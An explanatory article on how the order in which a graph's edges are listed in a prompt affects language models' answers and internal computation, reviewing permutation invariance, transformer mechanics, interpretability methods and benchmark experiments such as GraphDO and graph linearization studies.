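# Edge-order sensitivity when graphs are given to language models as text

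## Graphs, edge lists and transformers

Edge-order sensitivity is the tendency of language models to answer the same question about a graph differently when the text lists the graph's edges in a different order. In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes together with a set of edges, each of which links two nodes. Road networks, molecules and family trees all have this form. The edges have no order because they form a set. But a language model takes in a sequence of tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols into which software cuts a text), so whoever puts a graph into a prompt has to write the edges in some order, even though that order carries no information about the graph.

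### One graph, written three ways

In a directed graph, each edge runs from a source node to a target node. One example has five nodes, s, a, b, c and t, and four edges. Three edges form the path s → a → b → t, and the fourth is a side edge, a → c. A typical task is to find the route from s to t. The only choice is at a, where b leads to t and c is a dead end.

Computer science has three standard data structures for such a graph. An edge list gives the edges one by one:

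(s, a), (a, b), (b, t), (a, c)

An adjacency list gives each node with its neighbours:

s: a; a: b, c; b: t; c: none; t: none

An adjacency matrix is a table with one row and one column per node. It has a 1 wherever an edge runs from the row's node to the column's node, and a 0 everywhere else:

| | s | a | b | c | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
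| **b** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **t** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A serialization is a particular way of writing a graph as a sequence of tokens, and any data structure can be serialized in many ways. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) prints one graph of 19 nodes and 33 edges as a sorted edge list, a shuffled edge list, an adjacency list in short sentences, a JSON file and Python code, among other forms.

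The data structures differ in how much their order can vary. In an edge list the edges can come in any order, so the two edges that leave a may end up far apart. In the list above, the edge from b to t stands between them. An adjacency list allows reordering of the nodes' entries and of the neighbours within each entry, but b and c always stay together in the entry for a. A matrix is fully determined once the nodes have an order, but it is longer. It has n² entries for n nodes, 25 in this case, while the edge list needs only eight node names.

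### Counting the equivalent texts

A graph with m edges has m! edge orders, where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. The example has 4! = 24 orders. The order above lists the path's edges first, in path order. The order (b, t), (a, c), (a, b), (s, a) lists the path's edges in reverse, with the dead end between two of them.

Node names are also arbitrary. Node relabeling changes the names of nodes but not which nodes are linked, and n names can be assigned to n nodes in n! ways. Edges in an undirected graph have no direction, so each can be written as (u, v) or (v, u), which gives 2^m choices of endpoint order for m edges. This doesn't apply to directed graphs, where swapping the endpoints would reverse the edge.

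In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find paths in larger graphs. Each graph was a tree with 16 nodes and therefore 15 edges, since a tree always has one edge fewer than it has nodes.

| Free choice | Number of ways | Example (n = 5, m = 4) | Tree (n = 16, m = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge order | m! | 24 | 1,307,674,368,000 |
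| Node labeling | n! | 120 | 20,922,789,888,000 |
| Endpoint order, undirected graphs only | 2^m | 16 | 32,768 |

Multiplying the number of edge orders by the number of node labelings gives 24 × 120 = 2,880 edge lists for the directed example and about 2.7 × 10²⁵ combinations for the tree. If the edges were undirected and the node names fixed, the example would have 24 × 16 = 384 edge lists and the tree about 4.3 × 10¹⁶.

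There are at most n! different sets of edges, because two labelings of a symmetric graph can produce the same set. In the undirected version of the example, s and c are each connected only to node a, so swapping their labels changes nothing, and the 120 labelings yield only 60 different sets of edges.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a model on 150,000 trees and shuffled the edge lists so that it could not rely on simple heuristics. The edges of a single tree can be listed in more than eight million times as many orders as there are trees in the training set. A model cannot memorize that all these lists describe the same tree, so if its answers are stable across orders, it must have generalized.

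### Permutation invariance and graph neural networks

Mathematicians express the reordering of nodes with a permutation matrix P, a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. If A is the adjacency matrix, then PAPᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns rearranged in the same way (Pᵀ is P with rows and columns exchanged). Hamilton's textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* gives two conditions, one of which any function f on graphs should ideally meet for every P:

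- Permutation invariance: f(PAPᵀ) = f(A)
- Permutation equivariance: f(PAPᵀ) = P f(A)

Invariance suits answers about the whole graph, such as the number of edges. This is the sum of all entries of A, which is 4 however the nodes are ordered. Equivariance suits answers that give one value per node, where each value should move with its node. For example, counting the edges that leave each node gives (1, 2, 1, 0, 0) in the order s, a, b, c, t. If a and b trade places in the matrix, the result is (1, 1, 2, 0, 0). The counts move with their nodes under any reordering P, because they are given by A**1**, where **1** is a column of ones, and PAPᵀ**1** = PA**1** since rearranging a column of ones doesn't change it. When nodes also carry data, in a table X with one row per node, *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) states the invariance condition as f(PX, PAPᵀ) = f(X, A).

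An ordinary neural network does not meet these conditions. If an engineer joins the rows of A into one long vector and feeds it to the network, each cell of the matrix has its own weights. Moving a and b to different rows therefore changes the weights applied to the edge from a to b.

Graph neural networks avoid this by design. Such a network holds a vector for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round, it combines the vectors of the node's neighbours into one, then computes the node's new vector from the old one and the combined one. This procedure is equivariant for two reasons. First, the combining step gives the same result in any order. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, gives the sum, the average and the maximum as examples of suitable operations. Second, the update rule is the same at every node, so no weight belongs to a particular row number. In the example,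 node a receives the sum of the vectors of s, b and c (counting neighbours in both directions), which is the same in all six orders of adding. For an invariant answer about the whole graph, the network combines all the node vectors once more at the end.

One could also take any order-dependent network, run it on every ordering and average the results. *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) calls this trivial in theory and of little practical interest, because n items have n! orderings. Janossy pooling applies the same idea to the neighbours of one node. Even there, the full average usually takes too much computation, and according to *The Graph Neural Network Model*, practitioners either average over a random sample of orders or adopt a canonical order, which is set by a fixed rule. For example, sorting an edge list by node number gives every labeled graph exactly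 one edge order.

The conditions on PAPᵀ concern only node order, because an adjacency matrix contains no edge order. An edge list does, so for a function g that takes the edges e₁, …, eₘ in sequence, the corresponding condition is that g(e₁, …, eₘ) must equal g of the same edges in any other order. Language models have no built-in guarantee of either invariance, according to Herbst and colleagues. A large enough network could in principle approximate an invariant function, but it could also learn regularities in how its training graphs were written. Herbst and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which the node that answers the question always has the highest number, so a model can find it without using the edges.

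### How a transformer processes an edge list

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For the model of Brinkmann and colleagues, the input is about as simple as a graph in text can be. The edge list is a run of token pairs, followed by the goal node and the starting node, and the model has to continue with the path. In this format the running example is a sequence of ten tokens, s a a b b t a c t s, and the correct continuation is a b t. (The actual model uses separate tokens for a node as source and as target.)

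The transformer first turns each token into a vector. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In symbols, the vector at position i after layer ℓ is

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + attentionᵢ(ℓ) + MLPᵢ(ℓ)

where the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

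Attention is the part that moves information between positions, through units called heads. For position i, a head computes a weight wᵢⱼ for each position j, based on how well a "query" vector from i matches a "key" vector from j. The weights add up to one. The head then forms the weighted sum of "value" vectors, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at i. If nearly all the weight at b in the pair a b falls on a, the head copies information about a to the position of b, which then holds information about both ends of the edge.

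This weighted sum closely resembles the combining step of a graph neural network, and Veličković shows that a transformer is in effect a graph neural network in which every token is a neighbour of every other. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, a model with attention alone could not distinguish adjacent tokens from distant ones, and the edge from a to b would look the same as the edge from b to a. Transformers therefore need a positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence. Some models add a different vector for each position at the start, while many newer ones rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position.

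Most language models also have a causal mask, which suits them because they predict each token from those before it. The mask sets wᵢⱼ to zero whenever j comes after i, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the pair a b, the position of b can take in information about a, but not the reverse. Brinkmann and colleagues cite the mask as the reason the first token of a pair does not come to hold the complete edge in their model. The same restriction applies across the list, so the model can process each edge using only that edge and the ones before it. Together, the mask and the encoding make the computation depend on edge order.

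### Circuits, activation patching and faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of this work looks for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce most of its behaviour on some task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the whole model as a graph of computations whose nodes are attention layers, MLPs or smaller units, and defines a circuit as a part of that graph.

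There are two graphs to distinguish, one in the prompt and one in the model. Papers on circuits call the links in the model's graph "edges". Below, *edge* always means a link between two nodes of the input graph, and *connection* means a link between two components of the model.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call their definition of a circuit operational, because the circuit that researchers find depends on how they divide the model into components, select connections and measure success. A circuit also doesn't have to be the smallest one that performs the task.

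The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which replaces an activation (the numbers a model component outputs) with the one from another input and measures the effect on the model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's output with the saved one. If the model now leans towards "Paris" and away from "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

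Denoising patches activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches activations from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt to test whether the original activations were necessary. The results can differ because, if one component needs correct input from two others, corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't restore it.

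For the running example, changing one token could give the corrupted prompt (s, a), (a, b), (c, t), (a, c). The route is now s → a → c → t, so the correct step after a changes from b to c. Patching between the two prompts would reveal which components carry the information about which node leads to t. But because the edges stay in the same positions, the experiment could not show whether a component responds to the edge itself or to whichever edge is listed third.

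Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difficulty for ordinary sentences. Activation patching traces only what differs between two prompts. In their example, John and Mary go to a store, John gives milk to someone, and the model should answer "Mary", the second name. If the other prompt makes Mary the giver, the answer becomes "John", the first name, so patching picks up both the name and its position. If the other prompt also swaps the opening names, the answer is still "John" but now in second position, so patching picks up only the name. The findings hold only for the kind of prompts used.

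Researchers test a candidate circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) runs the model on a clean prompt while overwriting every connection outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted run. The circuit is faithful if the prediction barely changes. The paper measures this change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the overwriting, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Other studies compare the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Either way, the score is an average over a set of prompts. If those prompts all list their edges in one canonical order, the score gives no evidence about the circuit's faithfulness under the other m! − 1 orders.

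## What it means for a model to be sensitive to edge order

A language model can be sensitive to edge order in three senses. Changing the order may change its accuracy over many graphs, its answer about a single graph, or only the computation it uses to reach the same answer. Each sense needs its own measure, because a model can look stable on one measure and unstable on another.

### Accuracy and answers

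Accuracy sensitivity is a difference in mean accuracy between ordering rules. An ordering rule R is any procedure that turns a graph into an edge list, such as shuffling at random or sorting by node number. If Acc(R) is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when R orders the edges, the measure is

Acc(R₁) − Acc(R₂)

with the same graphs and questions on both sides. For more than two rules, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, compute the variance of accuracy across the rules. That number depends on which rules are in the set, so it is only useful for comparing tasks or models under the same ones.

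Answer sensitivity means that the answer to one question about one graph changes between orders. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, give an exact measure, which they apply to the order of images, text passages and answer options. They put each of N questions to a model under K orders:

flipᵢ = 1 if question i receives more than one distinct answer, otherwise 0

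flip rate = (flip₁ + … + flip_N) / N

This rate tends to rise with K. Suppose a model answers b under 90% of a graph's edge orders and c under the other 10%. The probability of getting different answers is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 18% with two randomly drawn orders, and the probability of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶ = 47% with six. Flip rates from studies with different K are therefore not comparable. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) instead uses a consensus ratio, the share of orders that produce the most common answer, which would be 90% here. The paper computes it over all 24 orders of four answer options. Computing it over every edge order would also be feasible for the running example, which has 24, but not for a tree with 15 edges.

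Some flips occur even when the order stays the same, because commercial models can answer an identical prompt differently on repeated calls, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also ran one fixed order six times and subtracted its flip rate from the rate with reordering. On medical questions about sets of images, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a flip rate of 10% with reordering and 3% without, which leaves seven percentage points attributable to order. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 14% and 10%, so most of its apparent sensitivity was noise.

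Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same. A topological sort, for example, lists the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge runs from an earlier node to a later one. The graph in the running example has three such orderings (s a b t c, s a b c t and s a c b t), and a model could switch between them without being wrong. For numerical answers, Herbst and colleagues measure how far apart a model's outputs are, which distinguishes small variations from large ones.

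If a model's accuracy differs between two edge orders, some of its answers must have flipped, but answers can also flip without changing accuracy. Suppose that, out of N questions, the model gets n₁ right only under the first order and n₂ right only under the second. The accuracy difference is (n₁ − n₂)/N, so flips in opposite directions cancel. The flip rate includes both kinds of flip, so it is at least (n₁ + n₂)/N.

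Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions can change often with almost no net effect on accuracy. They rotated the options so that the correct one appeared in each position once. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, its accuracy varied little with the position of the correct option, with a standard deviation of 0.81 percentage points, but the rotation changed its answer to 53% of the questions. Models can also be equally consistent but differ in accuracy. In *SCORE* (2025), two versions of Llama 70B were both 76% consistent when the options were reordered, but the newer one was 9.6% more accurate.

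### Internal computation

A model is internally sensitive to edge order if it computes its answer differently when the order changes, even if the answer stays the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a measure that could be applied to edge orders. The researcher patches each connection in the model and records the average change in performance over a set of prompts. Doing this for two ordering rules gives two lists of importance scores. Their Spearman correlation ρ is 1 if both lists rank the connections identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

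Sun applied this to addition, where the order of the two numbers doesn't change the sum, just as the order of edges doesn't change the graph. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy clearly differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed it by more than 20%.

A correlation of this kind means little without a baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits by their overlap, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two methods for finding circuits, applied to the same task, gave an overlap of only 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. So a low overlap between edge orders could come from the method, and a high one could reflect components that the model uses for everything. A fairer test keeps the method fixed and compares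 two rules with two fresh samples of prompts, R₁ and R₁′, under the same rule:

internal sensitivity = ρ(R₁, R₁′) − ρ(R₁, R₂)

Importance scores show only which connections matter, and a model could use the same connections to carry different information. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined what the activations carry, using lists of associated words such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The researchers designed their prompts so that each candidate method of retrieval would produce a different answer after patching. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B found words in the first and last groups mainly by the group's position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour, and the model relied more on the queried word or on a direct pointer to the answer. If models read edge lists similarly, moving an edge from the end to the middle would change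 how they look it up, even if the answer stayed the same.

### Six invented graphs

The results below are invented. Each graph has a fork like the one at node a in the running example. Order B lists the same edges as order A, in reverse. The model either follows the edges to the goal ("search"), which always gives the right branch, or takes whichever branch is listed first ("first branch").

| Graph | Order A | Order B | Answer flips | Method changes |
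|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, search | right, search | no | no |
| 2 | right, search | right, first branch | no | yes |
| 3 | right, search | wrong, first branch | yes | yes |
| 4 | right, first branch | wrong, first branch | yes | no |
| 5 | wrong, first branch | right, first branch | yes | no |
| 6 | wrong, first branch | right, search | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **4 of 6 right** | **4 of 6 right** | **4 of 6** | **3 of 6** |

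Accuracy is the same under both edge orders, although four of the six answers flip. On graph 2, the model reaches the same answer under both orders but by different methods. On graphs 4 and 5, it uses the same method under both orders, and the answer flips because that method depends on the order. A study of circuits could therefore find the same components active under both orders even though the model is far from invariant to edge order.

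### Why an order can matter

An edge order *leaks the answer* if a reader could find the answer from positions in the list without working out which nodes are linked. If a dataset always listed the correct branch first, always choosing the first branch would score 100%. Node numbers can also leak the answer. In the bipartite matching problems used by Herbst and colleagues, the correct solution always splits the nodes into those from 1 to x and those from x + 1 to n. Fine-tuning can teach a model this pattern, and performance fell when the researchers renumbered the nodes.

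An order *helps the computation* if the reader still needs the edges but has less to do. For example, a reader might go through the list from left to right and record the nodes reached from s, adding an edge's target whenever its source is already recorded. If the list is (s, a), (a, b), (b, t), (a, c), this reader reaches t in one pass. If the list is reversed, the first pass adds only a, the second adds c and b, and the third adds t.

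Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with logical rules of the form "if A then B". All four models they tested did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. The models tended to apply rules in the order given, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often made up a fact that let them use it. On problems with 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo made up facts in 1.5% of cases when the rules were in proof order and in at least 10% for every other order tested. However, putting the rules in proof order requires knowing the proof, so part of the benefit may come from leaking information about the proof into the prompt.

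In information-theoretic terms, neither kind of edge order adds information about the answer, because the graph and the question already determine it. Orders differ only in how much work the model must still do to find the answer, and an order that helps the model differs only in degree from one that leaks the answer.

An *arbitrary reaction* is a change in a model's answer between two edge orders that leak nothing and require the same work. For example, the lists (s, a), (a, b), (a, c), (b, t) and (s, a), (a, c), (a, b), (b, t) both take a single pass and differ only in which branch from a comes first. If a model goes to b with one list and to c with the other, neither leakage nor workload explains the change.

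One way to separate workload from arbitrary reactions is to let the model reason for longer, since it could then go through the list several times or sort it first. On hard medical questions, Paruchuri and colleagues cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 41% to 28% by raising its reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens. On easier questions, the rate stayed around 10%. We would expect these results if extra reasoning removed only the flips caused by workload, but the test involved text passages and answer options and did not isolate the cause.

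By the formal definition, every flip is a failure of invariance. This is clearly right when the model reacts arbitrarily to edge order. A wrong answer is more excusable when the order makes the problem harder, but it is still a failure, of capacity rather than bias, because the prompt contains all the edges. Internal sensitivity to order is not in itself a failure of invariance, since a model can legitimately use a helpful order if it also answers correctly without it. Similarly, a program that checks whether a list is sorted, and searches it faster if so, does different work depending on the list's order but always returns the same result.

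### Hard cases

Breadth-first search explores a graph level by level, visiting a node's neighbours, then their neighbours. If the edges are listed in this order from the query's start node, closer nodes appear earlier. For the running example, the list is (s, a), (a, b), (a, c), (b, t). A reader can find a shortest path by working back from the goal and taking the first edge that contains each node. Here those edges are (b, t) for t, (a, b) for b and (s, a) for a. This is a legitimate use of information, because it works for every list written this way and the prompt's author needs only the question to write one. But the author has already done the search by ordering the edges, so a high score is no evidence that the model can search. A model would fail if it used this method on a list that starts from some other node.

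Ge and colleagues start their breadth-first lists from a random node, which is the query's start node only by chance. Their shortest-path graphs also have weighted edges, so even a list that began at the query's start node would reveal the number of steps, not the length of the route. Leaked distances are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain they report for breadth-first order.

Ge and colleagues also tested a ranking that depends on the question. PageRank scores nodes by how much the graph's links lead to them, and its personalized version favours nodes near a chosen set. The edges of high-scoring nodes are listed first. When the question is whether two nodes are connected, the chosen set is those two nodes. This order is legitimate because anyone who can ask the question can build it. For the shortest-path task, though, the chosen set is the nodes on the correct path, and for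 cycle detection it is the nodes of the cycle, if there is one. These orders leak the answer, which is a flaw in the experiment rather than in a model that uses the leak. The Hamilton path task, which asks for a path through every node, doesn't have this problem because the chosen set is the whole graph. GPT-3.5 Turbo still did worse with the personalized order than with breadth-first order on both affected tasks, so a model doesn't necessarily exploit a leak.

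Sorting the edges after relabeling the nodes doesn't hold edge order constant. If nodes s, a, b, c, t are numbered 1 to 5, the sorted list is (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5). Swapping the numbers of b and c and sorting again gives (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (4, 5), in which the dead end now comes before the branch that leads to t. Herbst and colleagues sort after relabeling to keep random shuffling out of the comparison, which it does, but the edges still change places. If the model's answer is different when translated back into the old names, that is a failure of invariance, because neither the new names nor the new order changes the graph. But either could have caused the difference, so to attribute it to edge order, a researcher would need to test all four combinations of old and new names with old and new order.

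The correct answer to a question about the list itself, such as "which edge comes first?", depends on the order of the edges, so a model's answer should change with the order. Each edge of the running example comes first in 6 of the 24 orders, so a model that always named the same edge would be right a quarter of the time. An edge list can also be a sequence of events, for example if it records friendships in the order in which they formed, and here too the answer should change with the order. Other studies remove order-dependent items before measuring sensitivity. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of the 70 questions in one image dataset because they referred to an image's position, and Chen and colleagues dropped word problems that describe events in sequence if no other order preserved the answer.

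## Experiments that change only the order of the edges

To test edge order alone, a researcher changes only the order in which the edges are listed and keeps the graph, node names, wording and question fixed. Ge and colleagues built the GraphDO dataset for this purpose. It contains 1,700 graphs, each written in five orders, giving 8,500 cases.

### Five orders for the same graph

Five of the six tasks have 280 random graphs each. The graphs have 5 to 15 nodes, and each possible edge is present with probability 0.3, so a graph with 15 nodes has about 32 edges. These tasks are checking whether two nodes are connected, checking whether the graph contains a cycle, finding a Hamilton path, finding the shortest path in a weighted graph, and sorting a directed graph topologically. The sixth task, node classification, uses 300 subgraphs of citation networks with up to 50 papers each. In each subgraph,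 the model must predict one paper's missing category.

The table shows how each order is built, using the undirected version of the running example.

| Order | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffle the edges | (b, t), (s, a), (a, c), (a, b) |
| Breadth-first | Start somewhere at random and list all edges at one level before going deeper | (s, a), (a, b), (a, c), (b, t) |
| Depth-first | Follow one branch as far as it goes, then back up | (s, a), (a, b), (b, t), (a, c) |
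| PageRank | Rank the nodes by PageRank and list each node's edges in turn, skipping any already listed | (a, s), (a, b), (a, c), (b, t) |
| Personalized PageRank | The same, with a ranking that favours nodes chosen for the task | (a, s), (a, b), (a, c), (b, t) if s and t are chosen |

An ordinary traversal visits every node but can miss edges, so Ge and colleagues traverse the edges instead. They move from one edge to another that shares a node with it, and restart at random if part of the graph is still missing. On undirected graphs, the test does not fully isolate edge order, because the PageRank rules also change the order within each pair by putting the higher-ranked node first. For example, (s, a) becomes (a, s).

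The main model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a version from 2023. For all tasks except node classification, the researchers used five prompt styles: the bare question, the question with "Let's think step by step", solved examples, solved examples with their reasoning, and the last of these with an added instruction to construct the graph first. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the five styles:

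| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first | PageRank | Personalized PageRank | Largest gain in points | Same gain, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 78.36 | 89.43 | 85.21 | 83.79 | 82.50 | 11.1 | 14% |
| Cycle | 64.50 | 72.71 | 67.93 | 69.14 | 67.72 | 8.2 | 13% |
| Hamilton path | 31.50 | 42.86 | 52.43 | 37.64 | 37.93 | 20.9 | 66% |
| Topological sort | 46.93 | 55.43 | 63.21 | 53.14 | 54.93 | 16.3 | 35% |
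| Shortest path | 30.14 | 51.29 | 45.43 | 41.21 | 42.86 | 21.2 | 70% |

The paper highlights relative improvements, which look much larger than the differences in percentage points when the baseline is low. In the most extreme case, depth-first order with the bare question raised accuracy on Hamilton paths by 217%, from 10.71% to 33.93%, a gain of 23 percentage points.

Random order had the lowest average on every task, and the largest gains over it are well beyond chance. The Hamilton path task provides a check on the noise because its personalized ranking favours all nodes equally, so it should match the ordinary PageRank ranking except where nodes tie. The accuracies for these two rankings differ by at most 1.4 points in any prompt style, or four graphs out of 280. It is less certain that the gains would carry over to other graphs. With 280 graphs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error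 of three points, so the 3.4-point gain from depth-first order on cycle detection could easily be smaller on a new sample.

The gains on node classification were mostly smaller. PageRank order did best overall. It scored 75.33% against 70.00% for random order on one set of computer science papers, and 82.67% against 72.00% on one set of medical papers. Each of these sets has only 50 graphs, so the smaller difference amounts to fewer than three graphs.

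Edge order still mattered when the prompt asked for reasoning. On shortest paths, breadth-first order scored 15 points higher than random order with the bare question and 29 points higher with worked examples of reasoning. On Hamilton paths, the gain from depth-first order fell from 23 to 18 points when the worked examples were added.

Ge and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Qwen2, Mistral and Vicuna families. The patterns were similar but weaker, which they attribute to the models' weaker reasoning. This is plausible, since a model that fails under every order cannot show a difference between orders. The scoring also differed, with a program matching strings in GPT-3.5's answers and a GPT model judging the open models' answers.

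### Leakage and saved work

Some of these orders make the tasks much easier. In a breadth-first or depth-first list, every edge shares a node with an earlier one unless it starts a separate part of the graph. A reader can therefore go through the list once and count the new names in each edge:

- If one name is new, the edge extends the current part.
- If neither name is new, the edge closes a cycle.
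- If both names are new, the edge starts a part with no link to the previous ones.

This is enough to detect cycles and to decide connectivity, because two nodes are connected exactly when they appear in the same part of the list. It doesn't work on a randomly ordered list. In (a, b), (c, d), (b, c), the last edge has no new names, but there is no cycle.

This is saved work rather than leakage, by the earlier distinction. It is unclear how much GPT-3.5 benefited from this shortcut, because PageRank order offers no such guarantee and its accuracy was within 1.5 points of depth-first order on both tasks.

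For Hamilton paths, depth-first order can come closer to leaking the answer. As long as each edge starts where the last one ended, the listed edges form a path. On a small graph, this path may visit every node before the traversal has to backtrack, and the model can then copy the answer from the start of the list. Ge and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so the share of the 21-point gain that comes from copying is unknown.

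Ge and colleagues did test for leakage on shortest paths, using two extreme orders on a subset of the data. One put the edges of the correct path first, and the other followed the longest path between the two nodes. With worked examples of reasoning, the first order reached 78.57% accuracy, compared with 67.50% for breadth-first order on the full set. The second did about as well as random order. They argue that overlap with the answer cannot be the only factor, because even the shortest-path order stayed well below 100%. This doesn't follow, since a model can fail to use a leak. The longest-path result is more informative, because that order also places linked edges next to each other. Doing so therefore does not automatically help, although this order would also have misled a model that copied the first route it found.

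### Listing important nodes first

Xypolopoulos, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Linearization Methods for Reasoning on Graphs with Large Language Models*, ranked the nodes by importance and listed the edges of the top node first, then those of the next, and so on. They used three measures of importance: degree (the number of edges at a node), PageRank, and core number. A node's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to a group of nodes that each have at least k neighbours within the group.

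The random baseline averages results over five random edge orders with shuffled node labels. Some of the ranked lists also have random labels, so comparing these with the baseline isolates the effect of edge order. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy (%) on two collections of artificial graphs, with and without a solved example in the prompt.

| Graphs and prompt | Random | Core number | Degree | PageRank |
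|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWave, no example | 35.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 40.4 |
| GraphWave, one example | 38.8 | 40.5 | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| GraphQA, no example | 47.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| GraphQA, one example | 42.9 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 43.7 |

The paper lists 34.86 as the GraphWave baseline for both prompts, but the individual task scores average 35.6 and 38.8. With the corrected figures, changing only the edge order raised scores by 1 to 6 points. The larger gains the paper emphasizes come from changing the order and also renumbering the nodes.

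Part of even this gain comes from leakage of the answer in one task, which asks for the highest degree in the graph. If the list begins with all the edges of the highest-degree node, the answer is the number of edges in that opening block. On GraphQA without an example, degree order raised accuracy on this task from 9% to 26%, while core-number order reached only 16%. Leaving the task out reduces the average gain from degree order on GraphQA from 4.3 to 2.3 points.

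Another part may come from a change in the model's preferred answer. When asked whether a given edge exists in a GraphWave graph, Llama 3 8B was right 37% of the time under random order, below the 50% expected from guessing. Core-number order raised this to 52%. A model that answers "yes" too often could improve this much by answering "no" more often, without getting better at identifying which edges exist. For this reason, *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026), which tests whether models recognize two descriptions of the same graph, scores positive and negative cases separately. Xypolopoulos and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

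With the larger models, degree order could help with one question and hurt with another, even when the graphs were the same. For Llama 3 70B, without an example, it raised accuracy from 42% to 58% at recognizing which shape had been built into a graph, but lowered it from 83% to 78% at counting nodes. Qwen 2.5 14B improved from 55% to 62% on the first task and fell from 79% to 71% on the second.

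Xypolopoulos and colleagues also tested the default order, which lists edges as the graph-generating program produced them. It beat the random baseline in 18 of 30 comparisons across the two collections. The biggest difference was again on the highest degree, where accuracy on GraphQA without an example rose from 9% to 53%. The paper describes the default order as better on every GraphQA task except path existence, but its table also shows lower accuracy on shortest paths (28.5% against 37.7% without an example, and 41.9% against 44.6% with one).

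The default order can carry information about how the graph was made. The GraphWave generator first builds a ring or a chain and then attaches shapes such as stars and cliques, so the edges of a shape tend to stay together. This order raised accuracy on the shape question from 44% to 55% without an example, but lowered it from 67% to 56% with one example. The default lists also seem to keep the generator's node numbers, and if so, edge order does not explain all of the difference. For a star whose centre is node 0, the list (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) ends with the number 3, which is also the star's highest degree. A benchmark that leaves its graphs as generated may therefore overstate how well a model would do on a real-world graph, which comes with no such order.

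*GraCoRe* (2024), a benchmark of graph tasks, reports a similar advantage for sequential over random sorting, mainly on path problems. It attributes the advantage to renaming the nodes and ordering them sequentially, so it doesn't isolate the effect of edge order either.

### Position in the list and order of computation

Ge and colleagues suggest that orderly lists help because of "attention bias". In their hypothesis, positional encodings represent a graph's structure poorly when its edges are scattered, and attention gives too much weight to some parts of the list because of their position. The paper reports no attention measurements to support this.

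A preference for *nearby* edges fits the results better than a simple preference for early ones, because traversal puts linked edges close together. The breadth-first and depth-first lists start at a random place, so the edges that matter for the question have no fixed position, and favouring the start of the list would help on some graphs and hurt on others. A preference for early edges would also not explain why breadth-first order is better for shortest paths and depth-first order for Hamilton paths. That difference would make sense if these orders save the model work.

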